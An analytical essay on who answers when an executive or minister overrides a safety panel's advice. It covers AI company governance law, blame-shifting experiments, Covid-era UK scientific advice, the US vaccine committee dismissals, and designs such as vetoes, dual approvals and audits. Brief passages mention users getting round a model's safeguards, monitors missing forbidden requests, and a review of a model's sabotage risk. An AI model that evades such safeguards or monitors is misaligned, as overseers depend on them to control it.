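A written warning can decide such a case, because bad faith depends on what the directors knew. Suppose the panel's chair sent the board a note saying "the safeguards are insufficient and we advise a six-week delay". Directors who discussed the note and recorded their reasons could use it in their defence. If they filed it without discussion, shareholders could use it as evidence that they ignored a warning. Without the note, each director could say that nobody had told them, and the shareholders would have to argue that the board should have had a better system.

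Shareholders also need a copy of the panel's recommendation to describe it properly in a complaint. They can ask to inspect the company's records, but Delaware narrowed this right in 2025, mainly to formal documents such as board minutes and the papers that directors received. A recommendation in the board's papers is therefore much easier to obtain than one that went only to the chief executive. An executive who expects a lawsuit thus has a reason to brief the directors orally, or to keep the panel's advice out of their papers.

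Companies respond to incentives like this. In a 2024 antitrust ruling against Google, Judge Amit Mehta criticised how far the company had gone to avoid creating a paper trail. Employees had copied lawyers into ordinary messages, apparently so the company could claim the messages were confidential legal advice. Those messages were about competition, not safety, but an AI company could ask its safety panel to report through the legal department for the same reason. The panel's chair might also write "some residual concerns" when she would have said "do not release" in a meeting.

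A board also takes a risk if it has no record of safety advice. In the Blue Bell case, the minutes showed no discussion of food safety, and the court treated this as a sign that none had happened. But this risk mainly encourages boards to keep minutes that show directors discussing safety, which is easier to arrange than a frank warning from the panel. A company can be trusted to keep the panel's warning only if someone other than its management requires it in writing and can check that it exists. The Illinois auditor could do this if the auditor asks for the panel's recommendations as well as the company's policies.

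### What the attorneys general can enforce at OpenAI

In 2025, OpenAI made safety commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who can go to court to enforce them. The attorneys general also supervise charities, including the OpenAI Foundation. If the Foundation's directors neglected its mission, an attorney general could investigate, demand documents and ask a court to order compliance or, in a serious case, remove the directors. No other leading AI company faces quite the same supervision.

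This would help only in some versions of the example. If OpenAI's business directors had approved the release for the sake of shareholders' profits, they would have broken their commitment to consider only the mission on questions of safety. If management had ignored the Safety and Security Committee's attempt to halt the release, that would clearly be a breach. But if the chief executive had rejected the Safety Advisory Group's advice and the committee had done nothing, there would probably be no breach. The attorneys general might not hear of the rejection, because they depend on OpenAI, a whistleblower or the press to tell them.

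Both attorneys general are elected and have many other duties, and either state might be reluctant to act against a company that brings it jobs or revenue. Their power is therefore probably most useful as a threat. A director who knows that an attorney general could read the file has a good reason to ask for the panel's advice before the release.

### The White House accord and the evaluators inside

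On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes commitments on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These are sensible first steps, since a company without a board safety committee would gain a body above the chief executive, and an external auditor could tell that committee whether management was following the panel's advice.

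But Trump called the accord only "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, and no court can enforce it. Each company can apparently choose its own auditor, and the accord as reported does not commit the company to publishing the findings. A government could use other powers, such as export controls, against a company whose conduct it disliked, and the Federal Trade Commission might treat a broken public promise as deceptive if it misled consumers, but neither would be punishing the override itself.

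Earlier in September, in the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei had committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator with an employee's access could learn of an override within hours, far sooner than an attorney general or an annual auditor. That would be a large improvement, because outsiders now mostly learn what a company chooses to publish.

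The terms of access would determine whether anyone else heard about an override. If the evaluator needed the company's permission to publish, the override might stay as private as it is now. The company could also end the contract after a critical report. The evaluator would need a written right to tell the board and a regulator about an override without asking management first, and a contract that management could not cancel in response.

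There is little public evidence that the companies have carried out either set of promises. As of early December 2026, none of the six signatories appears to have published an external auditor's findings under the accord. Nor is it clear whether an embedded evaluator has begun work at Anthropic or OpenAI on the terms their chief executives described. Two or three months is not long to negotiate access to a company's most sensitive systems, so the delay alone is not a sign of bad faith. The compulsory version that Amodei proposed in November would at least stop a company from dropping its evaluators when they became inconvenient.

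### The instruments compared

The table applies each instrument to the release in the example, before any harm has happened.

| Instrument | Would an outsider learn of the override? | Who could question the company? | What could follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Probably only from a whistleblower | The attorney general | Up to $1m per violation, if the release broke the company's framework or the Act |
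| New York's RAISE Act | Probably not | The attorney general and a new state office | Up to $1m, then $3m, on the same condition |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Possibly, from the annual audit, with redactions | The auditor and the attorney general | Up to $1m, then $3m, on the same condition |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Only an auditor, if the company hires one | The auditor | Nothing directly |
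| EU AI Act and code of practice | The AI Office should, from the company's report on the model | The AI Office | A fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15m, if the company broke the Act |
| Delaware's oversight duty | Shareholders might, if the advice reached the board's papers | A court, if shareholders sue after the company suffers a loss | Damages or a settlement, which insurers may pay |
| OpenAI's commitments to two states | Only if someone tells the attorneys general or they ask | The attorneys general | A court order, if OpenAI broke a commitment |
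| White House accord | The external auditor might | The auditor and the board committee | Nothing legally enforceable |
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluator probably would, but perhaps nobody else | The evaluator | Publicity, if the evaluator is free to publish |

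## How blame moves between a panel and the people it advises

Most of the rules described so far work only if someone can point to an override. A decision-maker who expects trouble can avoid an override by making the panel look responsible for the decision. If this succeeds, the public blames the advisers, and the decision-maker has no override to explain.

In *The Blame Game* (2011), the political scientist Christopher Hood describes how officials try to avoid blame. He argues that people blame someone when they think a harm was avoidable and that person was responsible for it, so an official can try to change either belief. Hood groups the methods into presentation, agency and policy. Presentation methods include arguing that nobody could have prevented the harm. Agency methods involve rearranging who is formally responsible, and policy methods involve choosing whatever course will attract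 the least blame.

A safety panel can help a chief executive avoid blame in three ways. He can delegate the choice by giving the panel a binding vote on releases. He can keep the decision but use the panel's expertise to deflect blame, announcing that "the experts cleared it." If he also attends the panel's meetings and helps write its conclusions, outsiders can't separate its advice from his decision. Hood does not treat all blame avoidance as harmful. An executive who delegates a decision out of cowardice might still be giving it to people who are better at making it.

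### Who gets punished when someone delegates

The idea of leaving unpopular measures to others is at least as old as Machiavelli, who recommended it to princes. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) quotes him alongside a modern consultancy that advertised interim executives who could make unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent leaders would arrive "untainted". The paper then tests whether the tactic works.

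In an experiment in Zurich, students played in groups of four, and each group had 20 points to divide, each worth three Swiss francs. Player A could give everyone five points, or give himself and player B nine each and the two receivers one each. A could also hand B the choice between the same two splits. Afterwards one receiver, chosen at random, could give up a point to take up to seven points away from the other players. After an unfair split, that was the receiver's only point.

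| Who or what chose the unfair split | Average points taken from A | Average points taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| B, after A delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| B, when A could only be fair or delegate | 1.53 | 2.85 |
| A die, after A delegated to it | 2.98 | 0.68 |
| B, after A delegated, in a ten-round version | 0.86 | 3.09 |

A lost less than a third as many points to punishment when he let B make the unfair choice as when he made it himself. Players seemed to expect this, because 56% of them delegated when the receivers could punish and only 17% when they couldn't. Delegating also earned A the most, an average of 5.93 points after punishment, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. Over ten rounds, the receivers kept punishing mainly B, and the share of players who delegated rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second.

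Player B is an imperfect stand-in for a safety panel because B made the decision and profited from it. In 2013, the economists Regine Oexl and Zachary Grossman tested a closer match, an intermediary who could choose only between two unfair splits. The person who delegated still escaped some of the punishment, and the intermediary still received more of it, despite being unable to make the outcome fair. A panel that can only advise may therefore take much of the blame too.

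Using a spokesperson to deflect blame has limits. In *Shifting Blame?*, Garofalo and Rott had either the decision-maker or a spokesperson tell receivers about the split. When a spokesperson announced an unfair split, receivers punished both the spokesperson and the decision-maker. A chief executive who sends the panel's chair to announce a bad decision may get the chair blamed and still be blamed himself.

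Bartling and Fischbacher also propose a way to predict who will get the blame, based on how much each person's action raised the probability of the bad outcome. Suppose outsiders think an AI company has a 20% chance of releasing a dangerous model. Its panel calls the model safe, which raises the chance to 90%, and the chief executive then releases it, which raises the chance to 100%. The panel accounts for 70 of the 80 percentage points and the executive for 10, so the panel gets seven-eighths of the blame. If the panel had called the model unsafe, it would have lowered the chance, and the executive would get all the blame for releasing the model anyway.

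The split of blame depends on what outsiders believe about the executive. If they thought he would probably release the model whatever the panel said, they might put the chance of release at 85% before the panel advised him, and the panel's share of the blame would drop to a third. If they thought he always followed the panel's advice, its approval would raise the chance to 100% and the panel would get all the blame. An executive who fears a bad outcome can therefore shift blame to the panel by telling everyone beforehand that he always follows the experts. In the experiments, this measure predicted punishment better than measures based on the outcome or on people's intentions. The people it predicts will be blamed may not be the ones who deserve it.

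There is much less evidence about how people judge real leaders who follow or reject advice before a disaster. In one of the closer experiments, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults about a doctor who had received a recommendation from an AI system and then harmed a patient. When the system had recommended the standard treatment, people were less inclined to hold the doctor liable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. Rejecting a recommendation for an unusual treatment gave the doctor no similar protection. Voters may judge a minister quite differently, if only because many already support or oppose his party.

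### "Following the science"

In March 2020 Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, began giving press conferences on Covid-19 flanked by Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer. Ministers said that the science was leading their decisions. James Wilsdon, a professor of research policy, said this had worried him from the start because it blurred "the distinction between advice and decision-making" (Ball, 2022, *Muted and deferential, the UK’s scientists have failed the pandemic test*).

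The slogan "following the science" hid the political part of each decision, which was how much lost schooling or income people should accept to save lives. It let ministers act as if no one had made that trade-off, so no one had to defend it.

In May 2020 Thérèse Coffey, a cabinet minister, said that ministers could act only on the advice they had, and that if the science had been wrong, she would not be surprised if people thought the government had made the wrong decision. Wharton, Thompson and Forman, in *Scientists can advise, but only the government is responsible for policy*, warned that scientists could become "fall guys". The public could not easily check the scientists' advice, because the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) had until then kept its membership secret and rarely published its minutes.

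Ministers also influenced the advice through the questions they asked. The government's modelling group did not model a lockdown in early March 2020, apparently because its members did not think ministers were considering one (Michie, Ball, Wilsdon and colleagues, 2022, *Lessons from the UK's handling of Covid-19*). Before England lifted its remaining restrictions in July 2021, the modellers predicted how infections might develop afterwards. Nobody had asked them what would happen if the restrictions stayed, so there was no estimate of how many more infections lifting them would cause. Ministers could still truthfully say that they had consulted the modelling.

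These critics are not neutral, since two of them sat on advisory bodies during the pandemic, and Ball and Wilsdon appear in both accounts. The advisers also made mistakes. Triggle notes in *Scientific advice likely to face scrutiny* that key advisers admitted underestimating how fast the virus was spreading and overestimating their ability to control it. Coffey was therefore partly right about the science, but a minister who knows that advice may be wrong still has to decide how much to rely on it.

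### What the Covid-19 Inquiry changed

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry judged these decisions in its *Module 2, 2A, 2B, 2C Report* (Hallett, 2025). Its chair, Baroness Hallett, found that all four of the UK's governments had done "too little, too late" (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *November newsletter*, 2025). The failure to act sooner may have led to more than 20,000 deaths, according to *Covid Inquiry* (Dunton, 2025).

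Two of her 19 recommendations would make it harder to present a political decision as a scientific one. One is that governments should publish expert advice and the minutes of advisory groups as early as possible in an emergency, unless they have a good reason not to, such as national security. This includes economic and social advice, so the public could see what ministers had weighed against the science. The other is that advisers should have standard terms of appointment that explain their role and "the extent of their responsibility".

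The UK Government (2026) replied in March that it broadly agreed with Hallett's recommendations. In the foreword, a minister accepted that the previous government had failed to "turn scientific advice into coherent policy in a transparent, methodical way". The specific promises are weaker, since officials will "endeavour" to publish SAGE's papers as soon as practicable, under 2024 guidance to publish them "as and when appropriate". Ministers may hold advice back after considering the nature of the emergency, how mature the advice is and "public opinion". A minister who is about to reject popular advice could cite public opinion to delay publication until the argument is over. The government also said it already gives SAGE's members a document on their roles and responsibilities and would review their terms by 2027.

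Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, who had long criticised lockdowns, thought the inquiry went too easy on the scientists. In *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published* (2025), they complain that Hallett often describes governments acting on advice that proved wrong but does not explore why the advisers had left the underlying assumptions unchallenged. This is a fair question whatever one thinks of lockdowns, because an inquiry that looks only at how ministers used the advice can shift too much of the blame back to them.

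Bereaved families wanted names and accountability, but Island FM's *COVID-19 report goes a long way to answering inquiry's critics* describes these as beyond the inquiry's remit. A public inquiry in Britain cannot rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability, but it can criticise people by name. Any further consequences have to come from courts, Parliament or voters, and by November 2025 Johnson had left office and Parliament.

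### Replacing the committee instead of overriding it

A decision-maker who expects unwelcome advice can replace the people who give it. On 9 June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices. The committee recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and most private insurers must cover what it recommends.

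Kennedy said he wanted to restore public trust in vaccines. He cited the old members' financial ties to drug companies, according to *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers*, an article from Children's Health Defense, a group he used to lead. Aaron Siri, a lawyer who has represented Kennedy, says in *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit* that the old members promoted vaccines with little regard for safety, and that the new committee was at least a step towards balance.

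A financial conflict is a good reason to remove an adviser but a poor explanation for removing all of them. In a 2025 study in the medical journal JAMA, Genevieve Kanter and colleagues found that the share of the committee's members reporting a conflict fell from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024.

Two weeks before the dismissals, Kennedy told the CDC, without consulting the committee, to stop recommending the Covid-19 vaccine to pregnant women and healthy children. The new members he appointed voted to weaken the recommendations on Covid-19 vaccines and on the hepatitis B vaccine for most newborns, and the CDC adopted both changes. In January 2026 the CDC bypassed the committee again and cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11, acting on recommendations from the heads of three other health agencies.

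Kennedy therefore never had to reject a recommendation from the old committee on any of these points, and the CDC was following its advisers when it adopted the new committee's votes.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued, relying on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires such committees to be "fairly balanced" in their points of view and the work they have to do. In *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Judge Murphy (2026) concluded that the groups were likely to win. He wrote that, even on a generous reading, only six of the 15 members then serving had meaningful experience with vaccines. He accepted that the others might be experts in fields such as psychiatry or emergency medicine, but found that they appeared "distinctly unqualified" for this committee. He blocked 13 of the appointments and suspended all the new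 committee's votes and the January changes.

Retsef Levi, one of the blocked members, asked how a judge could assess scientists' qualifications. Murphy did so by comparing the members' published biographies with the committee's charter, which requires expertise in vaccines or immunisation. This took little knowledge of vaccines. The judges in the air quality cases similarly checked an agency's reasons without setting the limit themselves. Murphy's conclusion is less secure than it might be because the government gave him little beyond the biographies. Siri thinks the government's lawyers could easily have shown that the members were qualified, and suspects the lawyers weren't trying to win.

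The government appealed only the part of the order that blocked the appointments. Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026) reports that Chief Judge David Barron said at the 6 October hearing that Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to block the appointees. Murphy could therefore be right about the committee's balance and still have chosen the wrong remedy. The appeal was still pending later that month, when the health department was seeking nominations for new members.

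Murphy's order did not reinstate the 17 dismissed members, so nobody was giving the advice. The committee has not met since December 2025. In August 2026 regulators approved a new Moderna flu vaccine for people aged 50 and over, but private insurers do not have to cover it without the committee's recommendation. Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen* says this mostly affects people aged 50 to 64, who are too young for Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people.

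Those patients can't easily tell whom to blame. The government's lawyer told the appeal court that any new members Kennedy chose would also be challenged in court, which would make the delay Murphy's fault. Siri supports the dismissals but says the department could have appointed a new committee at any time.

The case suggests that a law on who may sit on a panel can partly restrain a decision-maker who replaces its members. Murphy's ruling on the committee relied on the new members' lack of expertise, not on Kennedy's reasons for dismissing the old ones. If Kennedy had chosen 17 vaccine specialists who shared his doubts, the medical groups would have had a much weaker case. A stronger rule would give members fixed terms and let a minister remove a member early only for a stated cause, such as an undeclared conflict of interest. A court could then review each removal separately.

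### How the fear of blame changes advice

Advisers who see colleagues lose their posts, as Nutt did in Britain, may start to write what the decision-maker wants to hear. The economist Canice Prendergast explained how this can happen in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993). A manager who can't observe whether a report is accurate may judge it by how well it matches his own impression. The writer then does best by guessing that impression and slanting the report towards it, even if neither of them wants a false answer.

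A panel may also soften its advice for good reasons. Suppose the members of an AI company's panel think a model needs 12 more weeks of safety work. They see a 20% chance that the chief executive will accept a 12-week delay and a 70% chance that he will accept a six-week one. If he allows no delay when he refuses, asking for 12 weeks gains an average of 2.4 weeks and asking for six gains 4.2. The softer request may well make the public safer. But if the executive agrees to six weeks and the model then causes harm, the record will show that he did exactly what his panel advised. The panel can avoid this by first putting in writing that it thinks 12 weeks are necessary, and then saying what it would settle for.

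Most of the evidence that panels soften their advice is testimony. Dominic Cummings, formerly Johnson's chief adviser, told MPs that scientists did not push for a lockdown in early March 2020 because they knew the prime minister did not believe in it. Jeremy Farrar, who sat on SAGE, said the minutes of some crucial meetings that month were too bland to convey how desperate the scientists felt. Both accounts, which Ball reports, are plausible, but Cummings had fallen out with Johnson by the time he testified, and bland minutes may reflect the habits of whoever wrote them. The scientists had also underestimated the spread of the virus, so some may have thought a lockdown could wait. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need the advisers' private estimates from before each meeting.

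Advisers who fear a court or the press more than their own minister have a reason to exaggerate danger. The L'Aquila prosecutions, for example, might encourage seismologists to do so. The best evidence for this effect comes from medicine. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) studied military hospitals, where American law barred active-duty soldiers, but not their families, from suing over negligent care. It found that doctors spent about 5% less on hospital care when patients could not sue, with no measurable harm to those patients.

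That result supports the idea that fear of liability makes professionals too cautious, but the effect is small and safety panels are in a different position. Their members are rarely sued, and a false alarm can also hurt them, because the decision-maker may stop listening. There seems to be no comparable study of safety panels, so how much they exaggerate risks, if they do, is largely a guess.

A forum, such as a company's board, could learn more about a panel's accuracy by checking its predictions about more common events. Disasters are too rare to show whether a 1% estimate was right, but an AI company's panel could also predict how many ways around a model's safeguards users will find in the first month, or how often the company's monitors will miss a forbidden request. After 50 such predictions, the board could see whether the panel's numbers were usually too high or too low. The panel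 would have to record its predictions before the release and send them straight to the board, so that neither the panel nor the chief executive could change them afterwards.

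## One rejected recommendation under six designs

The rules that a company or government adopts beforehand largely determine who must answer for an override. In an invented case, an AI company's safety panel reports on 1 June that a new model's safeguards against use for hacking fail too often. It advises delaying the release six weeks, until 13 July, to repair them. The chief executive wants to release the model on 1 June. If he does, criminals will use it in August to shut down the computers of several hospitals, and some patients will die. Nobody, including the panel, knows this in June.

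A fair comparison also has to consider that the panel may be wrong. In that case, the safeguards were good enough on 1 June and the six-week delay achieves nothing. A competitor takes the company's largest customer, and hospitals that could have used the model to diagnose patients go without it.

### Leaving the decision with the chief executive

If the advice is confidential, the panel sends a memo to the chief executive, who reads it and releases the model anyway. No director, regulator or customer sees the memo in June. After the attack, he can truthfully tell the board that safety staff reviewed the model, and the memo may surface only if somebody sues or leaks it. The directors will say they didn't know, but they may still have to explain why none of them asked. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), citing Singaporean company law, says that directors cannot rely on ignorance of something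 a reasonable inquiry would have revealed.

People who receive confidential advice tend to disclose it when it helps them. If the chief executive had followed the advice and the delay had proved needless, he would probably have shown the board the memo at once to explain why he lost the customer.

A duty to publish reasons would require him to post the panel's recommendation and his answer on 1 June. He could still release the model, but other people would have about two months to act. A hospital could strengthen its defences, and a regulator could ask for the test results. After the attack, anyone could compare his answer with the warning. However, criminals could also learn from the post that the safeguards were weak. If the duty applied only to refusals, it wouldn't cover a decision to delay the release, so he would explain the lost customer to the board in private.

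The company could instead make him sign for the risk, as NASA and the US military do. The document he signs contains the panel's objection and his acceptance of the remaining risk, and the board receives it before the release. The public may not see it until a lawsuit or an inquiry, but he can't then claim that the decision was collective or that he never saw the objection.

Such signatures normally cover only the risk of going ahead, not the harm from waiting, which here includes the customer the company loses and the patients who go without the model. The company could correct this by making whoever orders a delay sign a similar statement, with an estimate of the harm it will cause and a date for reviewing the delay.

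### Letting someone else stop the release

Suppose a committee of five directors can halt the release if three of them vote to do so. The panel sends the committee the report on 1 June, before the release. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, warn that a board that needs too large a majority or quorum may be biased towards inaction. Here, inaction means the model is released, so if one director is travelling and the other four split evenly, the release goes ahead. After the attack, the chief executive answers for releasing the model and the committee for failing to stop him.

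Stelling and colleagues describe a different rule at Naver, a South Korean internet company, whose framework gives the final decision to the board or its risk management committee. Under a rule like that, the model stays unreleased until the directors act.

If the committee halts the release needlessly, its members answer to the rest of the board and then to the shareholders. *Directors Duties in the Age of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that shareholders in Australia and Ireland would find it hard to challenge directors successfully for adopting AI or declining to adopt it. Courts would probably also defer to directors who delayed a model.

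If two approvals are required, the chief executive and a chief safety officer must both sign, so the release is delayed if they disagree. This stops more dangerous releases than a single approval would, but it also delays more safe ones. Suppose each would approve a dangerous model 20% of the time and block a safe one 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will approve a dangerous model 4% of the time, and at least one will block a safe model 19% of the time. If both rely on the same flawed report, most of the extra protection disappears.

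Each approver may also check less carefully because the other is checking. Schuett and colleagues worry that other teams might similarly assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on an ethics board's work. After the attack, both approvers have to answer for the release, and each can point out that the other also signed. If only the safety officer refused and the delay proves needless, she alone answers for it.

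Under an outside licence, a regulator makes the final decision instead of the company, and the chief executive must get its approval before releasing the model. The law should require him to include the panel's recommendation in his application, or the regulator might license the model without knowing what the panel recommended. After the attack, the regulator answers for granting the licence, and the company answers for what it wrote in the application. If the regulator wrongly refuses a licence, the company can appeal, but the patients waiting for the model probably can't.

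Jackson wants governments to have a power like this, but most have proposed less. In November 2026 Australia announced plans for a regulator of the most advanced AI. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the proposed duties. They include independent evaluation and rapid incident reporting, but do not include getting permission before releasing a model. Tam, in *United States*, describes bipartisan proposals in Congress for evaluations before deployment and ways to suspend dangerous systems. None had become law. A power to suspend could still help in the invented case if an official used it between June and August.

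### The designs side by side

| Design | Who decides | What record exists | Who sees it, and when | Who answers after the attack | Who answers for a needless delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential advice | Chief executive | The panel's memo, if someone keeps it | The chief executive on 1 June; others after a leak or lawsuit | The chief executive, but he can hide the warning | The chief executive, who can use the memo as a defence |
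| Published reasons | Chief executive | The recommendation and his answer | The public on 1 June | The chief executive | The chief executive, usually in private |
| Named signatory | Chief executive | His signed acceptance, with the panel's objection | The board before release; a court or inquiry later | The chief executive | The chief executive, though he signed nothing about the delay |
| Committee veto | Chief executive, unless the committee halts the release | The panel's report and the committee's votes | The committee before release; the full board afterwards | The chief executive and the committee | The committee |
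| Two approvals | Chief executive and safety officer | Two approvals, or a refusal | Both approvers before release; the board afterwards | Both approvers | Whoever refused |
| Outside licence | Regulator, if the company applies | The application and the regulator's decision | The regulator before release; the public when it publishes the decision | The regulator and the company | The regulator |

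The last column is hard to apply in practice. If the committee halts the release, the hospitals are never attacked, and nobody can prove that they would have been. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether the six-week delay saved lives or was unnecessary.

The company can at least check whether the panel's complaint was justified. On 13 July it could run the same hacking tests on the June version and the repaired version. If the old safeguards fail 300 times in 1,000 and the new ones fail 20 times, the delay led to better safeguards. If both fail 20 times, the panel's original result was probably a mistake, and the panel should explain the error.

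### Getting the advice to the directors

A committee can't use its veto well if it receives a softened version of the panel's report. This can happen because outside directors work part-time and depend for information on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes this problem and recommends an internal audit team that reports to the board and is independent of senior management.

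Schuett bases this on the Three Lines Model, which is popular in finance. He also applied it to AI in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). The people who provide the product are responsible for its risks, specialists support and challenge them, and internal auditors tell the board how well the arrangement works. A safety panel fits best among the specialists. In the invented case, the panel would tell the board how dangerous the model was, and the auditors would tell the board whether the panel had enough time and whether anyone had edited its report.

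Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) write in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that an internal audit team could examine release decisions and the controls on overrides. They expect governance audits to cost less than model audits because the auditors mainly interview people and read documents. They also suggest an unscheduled review when a company deploys a model without the required safety approvals. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks, so one that began on 1 June would finish between 13 and 27 July. That is too late to inform the release but early enough for the company to restrict the model before the attack.

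Schuett accepts that internal audit adds friction and that senior management can capture it. A chief executive who controlled the auditors' pay and promotion could easily do so. Gomez and colleagues add that a company's governance can look sound while its technical controls fail. Their example is Equifax, a credit agency that had documented its risks and procedures but left known security flaws unrepaired before its 2017 data breach.

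### The same advice to a minister

Now suppose a health minister wants public hospitals to start using the model on 1 June, and a government panel advises the same six-week delay. In this scenario, criminals will exploit the weak safeguards in August.

If the advice is confidential, the minister answers to a parliament that may not know about the warning. If he must publish his reasons, MPs can question him before most hospitals have installed the model. A signature could take the form of the written order that Grant and Blick want scientific advisers to be able to request. They worry about politicians using advisers as "human shields", and a signed order would make that harder.

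If a committee of specialists has a veto, or the chief scientific adviser must also approve, unelected people can stop an elected government's policy. Grant and Blick recall that by the end of 2020, some politicians and journalists were complaining that scientific advisers had more power than MPs, although the advisers could only give advice. That complaint would be much more serious if the advisers had a veto. Parliament could give the veto to a committee of MPs instead, but the minister's own party would often have a majority on it.

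Requiring a licence from an outside regulator would be more familiar, since drug regulators already decide which medicines companies may sell. Parliament would set the regulator's standard and could change it if licensing caused too much delay. The regulator would be accountable for how it applied the standard in this case, and the minister for proposing or keeping a bad standard.

The minister has to answer to both the patients hurt in the attack and those who waited for a better diagnosis under any design that leaves the decision with him. A chief executive answers mostly to directors and investors, who lose money from a delay but suffer only part of the harm from an attack.

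### Should specialists have a veto?

One argument for limiting specialists to advice is that a good decision-maker weighs the risk of an attack against the value of the model and is accountable for the whole result. Specialists who can stop the release also decide how much speed is worth, although they lose little if the product is late.

Panel members are also hard to hold to account. Voters can remove a government and directors can dismiss a chief executive, but an independent panel needs protection from people who dislike its decisions. Schuett and colleagues argue that a company should not be able to remove members of an ethics board for what they decide. The board needs that protection if it is to stand up to management, but it also removes the most obvious consequence for members who are always too cautious.

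Advisers may speak more freely if they don't make the final decision. A panel member who sees a 5% chance of disaster can simply report it. If her vote could delay a product worth billions, executives would have more reason to lobby or replace her.

Companies can also come under pressure to follow advice. Schuett and colleagues point out that board members can publish their advice or resign, employees can threaten to leave, and shareholders can put pressure on the company. In 2022 nine of the 11 members of an ethics board at Axon, the maker of Tasers, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. The resignations drew attention to the decision but effectively ended the board.

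The best argument for a veto is that accountability comes too late for the hospital patients. A chief executive can lose his job and reputation after the attack, but his loss is far smaller than the harm to other people. The threat of blame may therefore not deter him enough, especially if he is sure that the panel is wrong, whereas a veto works even if he doesn't fear blame.

The objections to specialists apply to the chief executive too. Nobody elected him, and most of the harm from an attack would fall on other people. A company can also end a needless delay as soon as it discovers the mistake, but it can't undo the deaths an attack causes. Delays can cause deaths too, but usually fewer than a disaster serious enough for anyone to consider a veto.

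A veto changes the outcome only when the panel wants to wait and the decision-maker would otherwise refuse. Let *q* be the share of these disputes in which the panel is right about the danger. Let *B* be the expected harm that a delay prevents when the panel is right, and *C* the cost of the delay. If a delay prevents nothing when the panel is wrong, the veto is worth having on average when *qB* is greater than *C*, or

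*q* > *C* / *B*.

With the earlier figures of $50m for the cost of delay and $80m for the harm prevented, the panel would have to be right in more than 62.5% of disputes. If the harm were twice as large, the panel would have to be right in just over 31%.

The two sides therefore disagree partly about *q*. A sensible executive accepts the panel's recommendation when the evidence for it is overwhelming, so the remaining disputes may be those where the panel's case is weakest. But if the executive resists because he ignores harm to outsiders, the panel may be right in most disputes. A veto is most useful where the potential harm is very large and the decision-maker answers mainly to people who won't suffer it. An AI company's riskiest releases fit that description better than most ministers' decisions do.

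For those releases, a limited veto is better than advice alone. It should cover only severe harm and expire after six weeks unless the panel gives new reasons to extend it. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a company's directors could overturn a binding decision if they reach the same majority as the ethics board. If five of six specialists voted to halt a release, ten of twelve directors would have to vote to allow it. The directors would then answer for the release, and they could overrule a divided panel more easily than a united one. A minister should normally keep the power to decide but have to publish his reasons before acting, unless an emergency makes that impossible.

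A company can't easily give its own staff a binding veto. Schuett and colleagues think it would need an external board and a contract, and even then it could break the contract and accept the legal consequences, which might cost less than the delay. They expected many companies to oppose such a board. The only ethics board they knew of with binding powers was Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on Facebook and Instagram content, not AI model releases. A law could create a stronger veto than a contract.

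Someone would also have to oversee the specialists. Schuett and colleagues suggest a central "meta oversight board" for several ethics boards, but that board would need oversight too. It would be simpler to require any panel that halts a release to publish the results of the repeat tests, with security details removed, and to take questions about them from the legislature or the company's directors.

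### When the reasons are secret

The chief executive may have good grounds for not publishing his reasons on 1 June. The reasons might describe exactly how to defeat the safeguards, or reveal which customer is about to leave. An executive with bad reasons can also claim they are too sensitive to publish, so someone independent has to read them.

Much of the record is less sensitive than the company may claim. Gomez and colleagues divide the information that auditors need into four types.

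| Type of information | Examples | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, policies | Low, though it may embarrass the company |
| Procedural | Test methods, system documentation | Moderate |
| Operational | Interviews, incident records | Medium to high |
| Technical | Model weights, test results, logs | Highest |

They consider technical information less important for auditing governance than for auditing a model. A public notice could therefore state that the panel advised a six-week delay and that the chief executive refused on 1 June for commercial reasons. Such a notice would give a hacker at most a hint, particularly if it left out which safeguard had failed.

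*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving outside auditors access to secret material. The auditors would give their full report to the board, executives and sometimes regulators, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. The proposal borrows "clean rooms" from company takeovers. In a clean room, a small team studies confidential files in isolation and stays out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. In the invented case, an auditor could read the hacking tests at the company's office and report whether the chief executive's reasons fitted the results.

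Gomez and colleagues describe a review in which the evaluators saw less than this. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on written answers, interviews and a checklist, and rated how strong the evidence was. This approach protects secrets well, but the evaluator has to trust much of what the company says.

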